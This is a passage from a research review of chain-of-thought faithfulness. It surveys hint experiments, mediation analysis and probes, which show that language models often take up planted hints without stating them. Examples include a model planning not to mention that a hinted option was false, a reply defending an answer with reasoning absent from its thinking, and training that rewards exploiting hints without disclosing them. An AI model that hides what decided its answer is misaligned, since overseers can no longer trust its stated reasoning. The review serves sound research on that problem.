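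The models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of this variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, scored 56.3% and 81.0%. A single model's rate can also vary widely between hints, which its average doesn't show. Qwen3.5-27B verbalized the grader hint 96.4% of the time and the professor's opinion 24.2% of the time.

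Longer reasoning was not more likely to include the hint either. OLMo-3-7B wrote the longest chains, with a median of 3,818 tokens, and verbalized 56.9% of hints. GPT-OSS-120B verbalized 84.9% with a median of 951 tokens. *Lie to Me* reports that Chen and colleagues found that chains that left out the hint were longer than those that included it. Lifting a limit on length may therefore help a model solve a problem without making it more likely to explain what influenced its answer.

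Nearly all of these hints point to wrong answers, which may affect how often models acknowledge them. *Lie to Me* cites Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A correct hint can go unmentioned when it agrees with the model's own working, because there is no conflict to discuss.

### The thinking and the reply

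A reasoning model can mention a hint in its thinking but not in its reply. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) measured how often this happens, using the experiments from *Lie to Me*. A program searched the thinking and the reply separately for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". The table covers 10,506 cases in which a model gave the hinted wrong answer.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
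|---|---|
| Thinking and reply | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Reply only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B used the words in its thinking 93% of the time but in none of its 819 replies. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-27B usually repeated in the reply what they had written in their thinking.

In the models with the widest gaps, the reply was usually just a letter. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash worked out in its thinking that A was correct, noted that the answer key gave C, and decided to reply with only "C". Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer. A one-letter reply has no room for an explanation, so most of the gap in those models may come from brevity.

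Brevity doesn't explain every case. In a question about diabetic patients and urinary catheters, the hint favoured option D, but DeepSeek-R1's thinking found a medical reason to prefer B. Its reply defended D with an argument that played no part in the thinking, that patients with diabetes produce more dilute urine and so fewer mineral deposits. In another case, GPT-OSS-120B's thinking included a plan not to mention that the hinted option was false.

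These figures are approximate because they come from a keyword search. The keywords for the earlier-conversation hint include "consistent", and those for data tags include "source", both of which are common in ordinary reasoning. Thinking that runs to thousands of tokens is much more likely than a short reply to include such a word by accident, so some of the cases in the "thinking only" row probably contain no real acknowledgment of the hint. The search can also miss a paraphrase such as "the person who asked seems knowledgeable". Still, anyone who reads only the reply will miss many admissions that the thinking contains, especially if the prompt asks for a short answer.

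### How the judge changes the result

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three judging methods to the 10,276 switched answers from *Lie to Me*. A search for 38 word patterns found verbalization in 74.4% of the chains. Having a panel of three language models vote on the chains where the search found none raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 read every chain and found verbalization in 69.7%. The 74.4% figure is the least certain, because the paper's own breakdown by hint implies about 82% for the search alone.

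Most of the disagreement concerned two types of hint:

| Hint | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Data tag | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Stolen answer | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Automatic grader | 80.6% | 77.7% |

A chain might mention that the professor chose B, analyse the chemistry, and conclude that the analysis also supports B. The search counts the hint as acknowledged because the chain mentions the professor. Sonnet classifies the same chain as not giving the professor as a reason, because it presents the chemical analysis as sufficient by itself. Among chains about the professor, the search and panel accepted 883 that Sonnet did not, while Sonnet accepted only two that the search and panel did not.

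Young considers both readings defensible, since mentioning a hint is different from admitting to relying on it. Sonnet's reading seems closer to what decided the answer. In all these cases the model gave a different answer without the hint, so a claim to have reached B independently is probably false. But Sonnet also counted a vague phrase about the "expected format" as a reference to the data tag, which was generous. No human labelled these chains, so nobody knows how often either method was right.

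The choice of judge can change which model looks most open. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models with the search and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with Sonnet as the judge, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third.

This helps explain why the figures for DeepSeek-R1 differ. Chen and colleagues' 39% covers six types of hint. Chua and Evans's 59% covers only the professor's opinion, and their judge counted a chain only if it described the switch. *Lie to Me* reported 74.8% when Sonnet judged the chains and 94.8% when the search and panel judged the same chains. It also used more explicit hints than Chen and colleagues, and the online service it used may have offered an updated version of R1.

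Comparisons within one study are safer, but only if the difference is large. When Chua and Evans tried several instructions for their judge, the rates of all their models rose or fell together. A gap as wide as the one between 59% and 7% would probably remain with a different judge, but a ten-point gap between two models in *Lie to Me* might disappear.

### Contradictions without a hint

Planted hints, such as a user's claim to have stolen the answer key, are artificial and rare in ordinary use. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning in prompts without such hints and, according to *Lie to Me*, found that it is frequent there too.

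One method uses pairs of questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" If X and Y differ in size, exactly one of the correct answers is yes. Suppose a model answers yes to both questions about two imaginary lakes. It first argues that lake X is bigger because it covers 900 square kilometres and lake Y covers 700. When the question is reversed, it says lake Y covers 950. Each argument looks reasonable by itself, and only comparing them reveals that the model changed lake Y's area to suit its answer.

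A single contradiction could be chance, since the model might have recalled a different number in each run. If the model repeatedly says yes to both versions, a bias towards "yes" is a more likely cause, and that bias appears in neither chain. This test needs no planted hint and no judge to decide what counts as an admission. It can show that the stated reasons don't account for both answers, but it can't identify the actual cause.

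Chua and Evans mention another kind of case that Arcuschin and colleagues examined, in which a model silently corrects an error. The chain contains a wrong step, and a later step uses the correct result without acknowledging the mistake. The final answer may be correct, but the steps as written don't lead to it.

### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A transformer spreads its computation over many layers and many internal values at once, so a chain of thought written as a sequence of sentences must leave some of it out. A chain may omit the professor and still describe other parts of the computation accurately. It may also mention the professor when the hint had no effect. In their view, a hint test is a useful measure of whether a model reports one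 known influence, but this is not the same as faithfulness.

They first reproduced the usual result with three kinds of hint, three sets of questions and three small models. In roughly 80% or more of the cases where the model switched its answer, its chain of thought didn't mention the hint. They then ran two other tests on those same chains. One replaced the whole chain with three dots and counted the chain as faithful if the answer changed. The other trained the model to forget one step of its reasoning, then checked whether its direct answer changed.

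By these measures, many of the chains that had failed the hint test were faithful. In Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains that the forgetting test could assess contained a step that mattered. The results with three dots varied widely, as the figures for one set of elementary science questions show:

| Model | Professor's opinion | Data tag | Black square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 of 233 (15%) | 39 of 484 (8%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |
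| Llama 3.2 3B | 16 of 54 (30%) | 13 of 36 (36%) | 21 of 39 (54%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15 of 120 (13%) | 1 of 471 (0.2%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Qwen3 32B | 31 of 55 (56%) | 36 of 146 (25%) | 47 of 65 (72%) |

So some chains of thought that never mention the hint still help produce the answer. Zaman and Srivastava also used mediation analysis to estimate how much of a hint's effect on the answer passes through the written reasoning.

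Their other evidence comes from sampling the same question many times. If a model leaves out the hint merely because it can't include everything, some of its chains should mention it. If the model can't or won't report the hint, more attempts shouldn't help. Their measure, faithful@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k chains verbalizes the hint:

faithful@k = average over questions of [1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)]

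Here n is the number of sampled answers that switched to the hinted option, and c is the number of those whose chain verbalizes the hint. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n, so the fraction is the chance that none of the k chosen chains verbalizes the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 answers per question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was data tags or black squares, these three models' averages barely rose. Qwen3 32B, the only reasoning model, improved with all three kinds of hint, but most with the professor's opinion.

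However, a reader normally sees one chain, and faithful@16 can be high even when few chains name the hint. If 40 answers switch and only 4 of their chains name the hint, faithful@1 is 10% but faithful@16 is 88%. The rise is also weak evidence of incompleteness, because the formula guarantees it for any question on which some but not all of the chains name the hint. Zaman and Srivastava reply that occasional luck would have produced similar growth for every kind of hint, and it did not. But by their own reasoning a flat curve is a sign of real unfaithfulness, and most of the models produced flat curves for two of the three hints, which also counts against their objection.

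The researchers also acknowledge that their judge was weak. To save money, they used a small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, which agreed with their own labels on 80% of 100 chains. Most of those chains didn't verbalize the hint, so a judge could score well by nearly always answering no. When this judge reported a verbalization, it was right 36% of the time, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Some chains that they counted as not mentioning the hint may therefore have mentioned it. They repeated the tests with dots and forgetting on chains that contained no words from the hint, and the general results held.

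That check did not cover faithful@k, where false positives do more harm. The judge wrongly accepted about 11% of the chains that did not verbalize the hint. If these errors were random, a set of 16 such chains would contain at least one false positive about 85% of the time, which is close to Gemma's score. The flat curves for the other hints show that the errors were not evenly distributed. They could still be common in chains that mention the professor in passing, which produced the steepest curve.

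Even with a perfect judge, the damage tests wouldn't fully resolve the problem that the hint test reveals, because a chain can affect an answer and still mislead its reader. In the train example, the false claim that a stop counts as moving leads the model to B, and deleting the claim changes the answer. The reader would conclude that the model had misunderstood the question, and might try rewording it instead of fixing the professor's sentence, which caused the error. Zaman and Srivastava's examples include chains like this, which are wrong as well as incomplete. After a hint, some added false statements, and one reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that nothing must obstruct.

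The omitted hint is usually what changed the answer, because hint tests keep only the cases where the answer switched. Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting the hint doesn't make every other sentence false, and they don't claim that all chains are faithful. But someone reading the chain still can't learn from it why the model chose B.

### Training models to report more

Training might make models report what influenced them even if a prompt can't, but ordinary training may discourage this. Many developers train models with a reward model, a second model that scores whole responses according to what people seem to prefer. Chua and Evans had no access to these reward models, so they asked GPT-4o to rate pairs of responses that gave the same hinted answer, one of which admitted the hint. Leaving out ties, GPT-4o preferred the response without the admission 63% to 71% of the time, depending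 on which model had written the pair. A reward model with this preference would teach a model to hide its hesitation and produce a smooth argument. A reward for the correct answer alone would treat both responses equally, which may be why reasoning models are more open. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o is a stand-in for the real reward models.

Models can also learn from examples to disclose what influenced their answers. DeepSeek trained a version of Llama 70B on chains of thought written by R1. The trained version mentioned the professor's opinion 48% of the time, while the original almost never did. The improvement was smaller for other hints, and the trained version reported following the black square in only 9% of cases, compared with 25% for R1.

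More training on correct answers doesn't seem to be enough to make a model's written reasoning show what decided its answer. *Lie to Me* reports that Chen and colleagues saw modest improvements that soon levelled off. When the training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Developers can instead reward the admission directly. Zaman and Srivastava discuss a method from Turpin and colleagues (2025) that trains models to state when they exploit a flaw in how their work is scored. They think it is unclear how far the effect spreads, because the test cases closely resembled the training cases. A model might learn to mention professors and answer keys without becoming more likely to disclose influences it had not seen in training.

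*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* takes a more general approach. A second model, the simulator, reads the first model's chain of thought and predicts how the first model would answer a changed version of the question. The first model earns a reward when its chain leads to a correct prediction. For the train question, the changed version might leave out the professor. The simulator could then correctly predict that the answer will go back to A if the chain includes the professor's influence, but would wrongly predict B if the chain gives only other reasons for B.

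This partly answers the objection about incompleteness, because the chain only has to include what someone would need to predict the model's behaviour. The reward also penalizes an argument that omits the real influence, even if the answer depends on that argument. But it covers only the changes to questions included in training. If none of those changes removes a certain kind of influence, training gives the model no particular incentive to report it.

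## How does a hint reach the answer?

A hint can act on the answer directly, or it can change the written reasoning, which then changes the answer. Researchers have found both effects, often in the same model. Their relative strength varies with the model and the kind of hint, and determines whether free reasoning can protect a model from a bias.

### Two routes

If the train question includes the professor's opinion that the answer is B, that hint is still in the prompt when the model chooses a letter, so it can make B more likely even after a correct calculation. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) describes eight cases on hard arithmetic problems in which the model worked out the right answer, noted that the hint was wrong, and then gave the hinted value.

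The hint can also change what the model writes, for example by leading it to argue that a stop counts as moving. If someone then deleted the professor's sentence from the prompt but kept the argument, the model would probably still pick B.

Researchers can separate the two routes by combining the prompt from one run with the reasoning from another and seeing which answer the model gives. This is a form of causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, here the chain of thought, and the part that doesn't.

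### Direct and indirect effects

Zaman and Srivastava used this method on chains that did not mention the hint. In their formulas, x is the question without the hint and x_h is the same question with it. The model writes chain c when given x and chain c_h when given x_h. The term p_h(prompt, chain) is the probability that the model assigns to the hinted option after a given prompt and chain.

natural direct effect = average over questions of [p_h(x_h, c) − p_h(x, c)]

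natural indirect effect = average over questions of [p_h(x, c_h) − p_h(x, c)]

For the direct effect, they add the hint to the prompt but keep the old reasoning. For the indirect effect, they leave the hint out but use the reasoning that the model wrote when it had the hint. These invented probabilities show how the formulas work:

| Probability of the hinted option | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
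|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.25 | not used |

The direct effect is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15, and the indirect effect is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30.

The total effect of the hint is p_h(x_h, c_h) − p_h(x, c), which depends on the probability in the cell that neither formula uses, so the two effects may not add up to the total. If the missing probability is 0.70, the total effect is 0.60, more than the sum of the two effects, 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45. This could happen if an argument for B has more influence when a professor also supports B. If the missing probability is 0.45, the total effect is only 0.35, because the hint adds little once the reasoning favours B.

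Statisticians often define the indirect effect as p_h(x_h, c_h) − p_h(x_h, c), which leaves the hint in the prompt. *Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Sample Selection Bias* (2025), a paper about access to liver transplants, uses this definition. The direct and indirect effects then always add up to the total effect. With a missing probability of 0.70, the indirect effect is 0.45, the direct effect is still 0.15, and the total is 0.60. Zaman and Srivastava's version instead measures how far the hinted reasoning sways a model that has no hint in its prompt.

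### Results by hint and model

When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was significantly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets, so reasoning that never mentioned the professor still passed on some of the professor's influence. The direct and indirect effects were often similar in size, but the direct effect was larger for Gemma 3 4B on both sets of science questions, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama 3 8B on StrategyQA and OpenBookQA.

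The pattern was clearer for the other two hints. The direct effect was generally larger for the data tag, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava attribute this to the tag stating the answer outright, which lets the model copy the answer and then justify it. A black square is subtler and may influence the answer more through the reasoning. The squares also swayed some models much less often than the tag did. Gemma switched to the tagged answer on 488 of 500 OpenBookQA questions but followed the squares on only 27, so its results for the squares are less certain.

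Larger models mostly showed the same pattern. Llama 3.3 70B had a non-zero indirect effect with every kind of hint. Qwen3 32B had a non-zero indirect effect with the professor's opinion on StrategyQA, but on OpenBookQA all its chains contained words from the hint, so there were none left to analyse.

With the data tag, however, Qwen's indirect effect was negative on both sets of questions. The reasoning it wrote with the tag in the prompt made the tagged answer less likely than its ordinary reasoning did. In the invented example, the hinted reasoning would lower the probability of B from 0.10 to 0.04, an indirect effect of −0.06. Qwen still switched to the tagged answer on 156 of 500 OpenBookQA questions and 173 of 229 StrategyQA questions, so most of the tag's influence probably affected the answer directly, not through the reasoning.

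Zaman and Srivastava suggest that reasoning models' chains of thought may suppress implicit hints. The evidence comes from one model and one kind of hint. The size of any such negative effect is also limited, because an option that starts with a probability of 0.10 can't lose more than 0.10.

The researchers also looked inside the models with the logit lens, a technique that converts the internal values at one layer into the words they would produce. Even when a chain of thought did not mention the hint, words from the hint were sometimes among the top five candidates inside the network. They tended to appear near the word "answer", at turning points such as "however", and at the start of numbered steps. The hint therefore seems to remain active while the model writes, although these traces don't prove that it changed any particular sentence.

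### Arguments or copied answers

A model can also produce a positive indirect effect by copying the conclusion at the end of the chain, such as "so the answer is B", without using any of the argument before it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) argues that models prioritize answer text when they read a finished chain. The hint might have caused only that conclusion, and the formula would still count the hint's whole effect as passing through the reasoning.

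The reverse experiment has the same weakness. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five models on questions about images while a user asserted a wrong answer. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly without this pressure. When the model gave in, they restored its earlier reasoning but left the user's wrong answer in place. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with figures, 79.2% of these answers became correct again. About a fifth did not, which suggests that a user's wrong answer can sometimes override sound reasoning. But the restored reasoning had led to the right answer before, so the model may have copied its conclusion. Islam and colleagues also limit their claim to tasks that need a lot of reasoning.

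Text in a model's thinking can change its answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), three models included an expected item in over 99% of their responses before researchers planted a hint in their thinking. With the hint, two Qwen models included the item less than 15% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 changed less, including it in about 26% of responses with an extreme hint and 44% with a plausible one. But researchers have to test the chain of thought one sentence at a time to learn whether a hint works through the argument or only through the argument's last line.

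### Nudged reasoning

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, ran such a test on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The model answered exam questions from MMLU 100 times without a hint and 100 times with a professor's opinion in favour of a wrong option. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong option at least 10 points more likely. For each question, they chose one chain that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and then did the following:

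1. They cut the chain after its first sentence.
2. They placed that sentence in the model's thinking, after a prompt with no hint.
3. They let the model finish its reasoning and answer, 100 times.
4. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on to the end.

As the transplanted part grew longer, the model gave the hinted answer more often. The rise was usually gradual, without a jump at any one sentence, which suggests that the hint didn't work only through a final statement of the answer. The unhinted model also tended to continue from the biased sentences instead of immediately rejecting them, so they can't have been obviously wrong.

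Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". While a model reasons, it repeatedly makes small choices, such as which fact to recall, how to present it, and whether to go back and check. The hint slightly biases many of these choices towards B. One sign is that the word "Wait", which these models often write before reconsidering, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained the hint.

This differs from post-hoc rationalization because the answer is still open when the reasoning starts. Macar and colleagues accept that the hinted answer encourages arguments in its favour, but they regard the result as genuine but biased reasoning. They point out that hints fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time, which would be odd if the model simply adopted the hinted answer and then defended it. If they are right, a reader may find no single lie in the chain of thought. *Unfaithful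 chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, likewise says that such chains sound plausible and are hard to detect by looking for gaps in the logic.

The gradual curve is limited evidence that the hint changed how the model reasoned. The researchers transplanted only chains that ended in the hinted answer, and a chain that reached the same wrong answer by an ordinary mistake, without a hint, might produce the same curve. The experiment does show how a wrong answer builds up over many sentences. The drop in the use of "Wait" is better evidence that the hint changed the reasoning.

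A second experiment in *Thought Branches* studied bias caused by a candidate's name. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a candidate for an IT job, and the researchers changed only the name on the résumé to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. They then grouped the sentences in the model's reasoning by meaning. On average over eight résumés, which groups appeared accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between a Black woman's name and a White man's name, and the mediation was statistically significant for five of the eight. This estimate comes from a regression, which can't distinguish a sentence that causes a decision from one that only states it. For example, Macar and colleagues note that "Therefore, the answer is no" nearly always comes before a no but has a very small effect of its own, because the earlier text has already determined the answer.

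### Confirmation bias

A model can favour an answer before it writes anything, even with no hint in the prompt. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied how this initial preference affects the reasoning. They called it a belief and measured it by the probability that the model gave to each option when it answered directly. A belief was strong if most of the probability was on one option. They then treated a chain-of-thought answer as two stages:

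P(answer, reasoning | question) = P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

The belief affected both stages. Most of the detailed analysis concerns Mistral 7B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday knowledge questions. When the model had a strong belief, its reasoning was shorter, focused on its favoured answer, and gave fewer reasons to reject the others. The reasoning also supported the original answer more often. Some of this is harmless, since a model may be confident because the question is easy. But Mistral also tended to keep its answer when it was confident and wrong.

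To test the second stage, Wan and colleagues gave a reader model reasoning written by another model and had it answer questions. They chose questions where the reasoning contained enough information to answer and supported a different answer from the one the reader model had initially preferred. The table gives the share of cases in which the reader model followed the reasoning.

| Questions | Reader model | Strong belief | Medium belief | Weak belief |
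|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | OLMo 2 7B | 50% | 64% | 78% |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | Mistral 7B | 51% | 72% | 83% |
| Social situations (SocialIQA) | OLMo 2 7B | 42% | 43% | 57% |
| Social situations (SocialIQA) | Mistral 7B | 38% | 57% | 70% |

When their belief was strong, the models rejected about half or more of the arguments against it. This is a version of the direct route, in which an initial preference outweighs the text the model has just read. A hint could plausibly have a similar effect by raising the probability of B before the reasoning starts, but Wan and colleagues did not test hints.

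The researchers expected the bias to be weaker when a model had less to recall and interpret. On StrategyQA, reasoning raised Mistral's accuracy by 3.5 points without the necessary facts in the prompt and by 7.4 points with them. Llama 3 8B also gained more from reasoning when it had the facts, but OLMo gained slightly less. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions where a calculation can contradict a first guess, reasoning raised all three models' accuracy by 13 to 28 points. These are small models from an earlier generation, and none was trained to reason at length.

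### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

Reasoning models write far more, but they may also settle on an answer long before they stop. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways to predict the final answer of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from the first part of their thinking:

- a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts the answer from the model's internal values;
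- forced answering, in which the researchers cut the thinking short and make the model choose;
- a monitor, which is another language model that reads the text so far and reports whether it indicates an answer.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the start, long before the monitor could predict the model's answer. On the much harder GPQA Diamond questions, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement, where zero means they improved equally fast. The difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS-120B.

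Reasoning is called "performative" when a model continues to deliberate in writing after its answer is settled. In 215 of 522 chains of thought on MMLU questions, the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's final answer a probability of at least 90% from beginning to end. For example, when asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same.

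Some of the hesitation was real. In the chains with steady high confidence, the model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realization less than half as often per step as in the others. On a question about Python, the probe predicted the answer for version 2 until the model noticed that the question specified version 3, and then the text and the probe's prediction changed together.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked only at problems where the thinking had clearly helped. They made the model answer after every sentence of its thinking and found that one sentence usually caused most of the rise in confidence. On average, this sentence came nearer the middle of the thinking than the end. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The text after that point, including many passages that looked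 like checks, hardly changed the answer.

They also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the decisive sentence, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs. When they changed 20% of the numbers up to that sentence, it stayed the same in 61%. The comparison somewhat favours the later text, because the model could still read the intact first part when the later numbers were changed, but had no intact part to rely on when the earlier ones were.

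The sharp jump and the gradual rise in *Thought Branches* are compatible because the two experiments measured different things. Scalena and colleagues demanded an answer at once, while Macar and colleagues let the model continue reasoning. A half-finished argument for B can make the model more likely to answer B eventually, even if it would not yet give that answer when interrupted. Many of Scalena and colleagues' problems were also mathematical, and a calculation may give no usable answer until its last necessary step. *The Last Word Often Wins* found a similar delay. When the researchers stopped a model after one step, it had the right answer in fewer than 5% of the cases that it eventually got right.

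Some decisions seem to come before any reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could often predict from a model's internal values whether it would use an external tool, sometimes before it wrote any reasoning. When they altered those values to favour the opposite decision, the model's behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning often justified the new decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) took a similar approach to final answers. When researchers steered models towards a wrong answer, some of the reasoning contained invented facts that supported it, and some reached a conclusion that did not follow from its premises.

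A probe may detect the option a model is about to mention rather than its final answer, because a model about to write "B" must represent B internally in either case. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained separate probes for the next option mentioned and the final answer. On an artificial reasoning task, just before Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a wrong option, the probes identified that option 97% of the time but the final answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. With another model and another kind of probe, on MMLU, the final answer was easier to identify than the next option. The problem therefore doesn't affect every probe, and the results of forced answering don't depend on probes.

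Mediation results are harder to interpret when a model chooses its answer before writing its reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava take a positive indirect effect as evidence that reasoning isn't purely post-hoc. But if a model settles on B because of a hint and then writes a convincing defence of B, that defence will also sway the same model when the hint is gone. The indirect effect therefore shows that the text can change an answer, but not whether it did so in the original run.

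### When reasoning should weaken a hint

Whether free reasoning reduces a bias depends on both routes. With free reasoning, the bias effect is the sum of two parts. The first is the hint's direct effect on the answer when the model is given the reasoning it writes without the hint. The second is the additional effect of replacing that reasoning with the reasoning it writes with the hint, while the hint stays in the prompt.

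Suppose that a hint raises the share of B answers from 20% to 50% when the model answers directly, a bias effect of 30 points. With its ordinary reasoning in place, the same hint raises the share only from 10% to 25%, or 15 points. The reasoning has resisted half of the hint's pull. The result then depends on how much of the bias the hinted reasoning carries, as two invented cases show:

| Percentage points | Hinted reasoning carries little | Hinted reasoning carries a lot |
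|---|---|---|
| Bias effect with direct answers | 30 | 30 |
| Direct effect left after ordinary reasoning | 15 | 15 |
| Added by the hinted reasoning | 5 | 45 |
| **Bias effect with free reasoning** | 20 | 60 |

Free reasoning weakens the bias only if it reduces the hint's influence by more than the hinted reasoning adds. Here, the reduction is 15 points, so the bias falls if the hinted reasoning adds less than 15 points and grows if it adds more. The amount added can be negative if the reasoning moves the answer away from the hint, as Qwen3 32B's did with the data tag.

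If this account is right, free reasoning should help most when the steps lead to a definite result that contradicts the hint. Once the model has worked out "3 h 10 min", for example, it is hard to justify the hinted 3 h 35 min. Free reasoning should help less, or do harm, on questions where a model can produce a plausible argument for any option. If the hint has settled the answer before the model writes its first sentence, a longer chain of thought may only add justification for that answer.

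## Does free reasoning weaken an injected bias?

Free reasoning often weakens the influence of a suggested answer but rarely removes it. In the largest direct comparison, five of six models followed a hint less often on factual questions when they reasoned first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it more often. Reasoning did not reliably reduce the influence of an irrelevant number. Few experiments test the same model with and without reasoning, and many of the best-known results on injected bias come only from models that were reasoning.

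### The comparison that answers the question

Researchers need to give one model the same questions in four conditions: with and without the hint, and with and without reasoning. In this invented example, each percentage is the share of answers in which the model picks the hinted wrong option.

| | No hint | Hint | Bias effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Free reasoning | 6% | 22% | 16 points |

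Reasoning reduces the bias effect by 14 points, from 30 to 16. The rate with the hint falls by 18 points, but 4 of those come from mistakes that reasoning prevents even without a hint. Testing the model only with reasoning would show that a bias of 16 points remains, but not whether reasoning had reduced it.

The reduction is harder to measure than either bias effect because it combines the sampling error of all four cells. With 100 separate answers in each cell, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 29 points, so reasoning might not have reduced the bias at all. With 1,000 answers in each cell, the interval runs from about 9 to 19 points.

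The bias effect can also shrink without the model becoming better at resisting hints. Suppose a hint works only when the model is unsure, and sways half of those answers. A model that answers directly is unsure on 60 of 100 questions, so the hint changes 30 answers. Reasoning settles 28 of those 60 questions and leaves 32, so the hint now changes only 16 answers, although it still sways half of the answers the model is unsure about. Users get fewer biased answers, but only on questions that reasoning helps to solve.

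High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model will resist pressure either. *CausalT5k* (2026) tested models on questions about cause and effect, then pressured them to change their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 75% of its right answers, and its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 27.3%. GPT-5.2 started lower, at 87.8%, but fell only to 84.5%.

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one creates a different problem, because the two also differ in their training. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) cites work by Knipper and colleagues in which two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, were more resistant to framing (the effect of presenting the same choice as a gain or a loss) but showed no comparable advantage on other biases. The advantage on framing could come from their training rather than from the reasoning they wrote before answering. Switching thinking on and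 off in one model avoids this problem.

### Nine hints in a model that always reasons

The modern work on injected bias starts with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). The paper tested three kinds of bias, including a user's suggestion and a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always A. Models argued for the wrong answers that these hints favoured and did not mention the hints. With a suggested answer, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by as much as 36 points when it reasoned. According to Chua and colleagues, reasoning sometimes led models to a biased answer when they would have given an unbiased one directly.

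Chua and colleagues extended the tests to nine hints. The table shows each hint's effect on GPT-3.5 while it reasoned, measured in most cases on 600 questions.

| Hint | What the model sees | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | The user thinks a wrong option may be right | 23 |
| "Are you sure?" | The user questions a right answer | 50 |
| Own earlier answer | A wrong answer in the model's own turn of the conversation | 33 |
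| Mislabelled example | The same question, with a wrong answer, among the examples | 36 |
| Wrong argument | An argument for a wrong option | 67 |
| Black squares | Squares beside the right answers in the examples, then beside a wrong option | 52 |
| Hindsight | Examples in which the result of a bet always matches its quality, then a bet where it doesn't | 34 |
| Irrelevant fact | A trivial fact about the first letter of a wrong option | 14 |
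| Option order | Two texts to compare, which then swap places | 51 |

For "Are you sure?" and option order, the figure is the share of answers that changed. This assumes that an unbiased model would never change its answer.

The wrong argument lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy the most, from 61.7% with no hint to 13.5%. Chua and colleagues suspect that the model copies faulty steps from the argument, whereas most of the other hints bias it towards a particular answer. If so, letting the model reason freely may not protect it much, because the prompt already contains faulty reasoning for it to repeat.

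These figures measure how much bias remains after reasoning, but not whether reasoning increased or reduced it. Chua and colleagues trained one version of the model on direct answers, but they tested that version with reasoning too.

One of their side observations comes closer to a comparison. In the "Are you sure?" test, GPT-3.5 first answered directly and reasoned only after the user challenged it. When it also reasoned before its first answer, it changed that answer much less often, because it copied its original argument. Copying would protect a wrong answer as well as a right one. The effect may also not hold for other models or other kinds of pressure, since *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that a rationale the researchers planted did more to keep an answer unchanged when nobody challenged it than when the model was under pressure.

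### Suggested answers with and without reasoning

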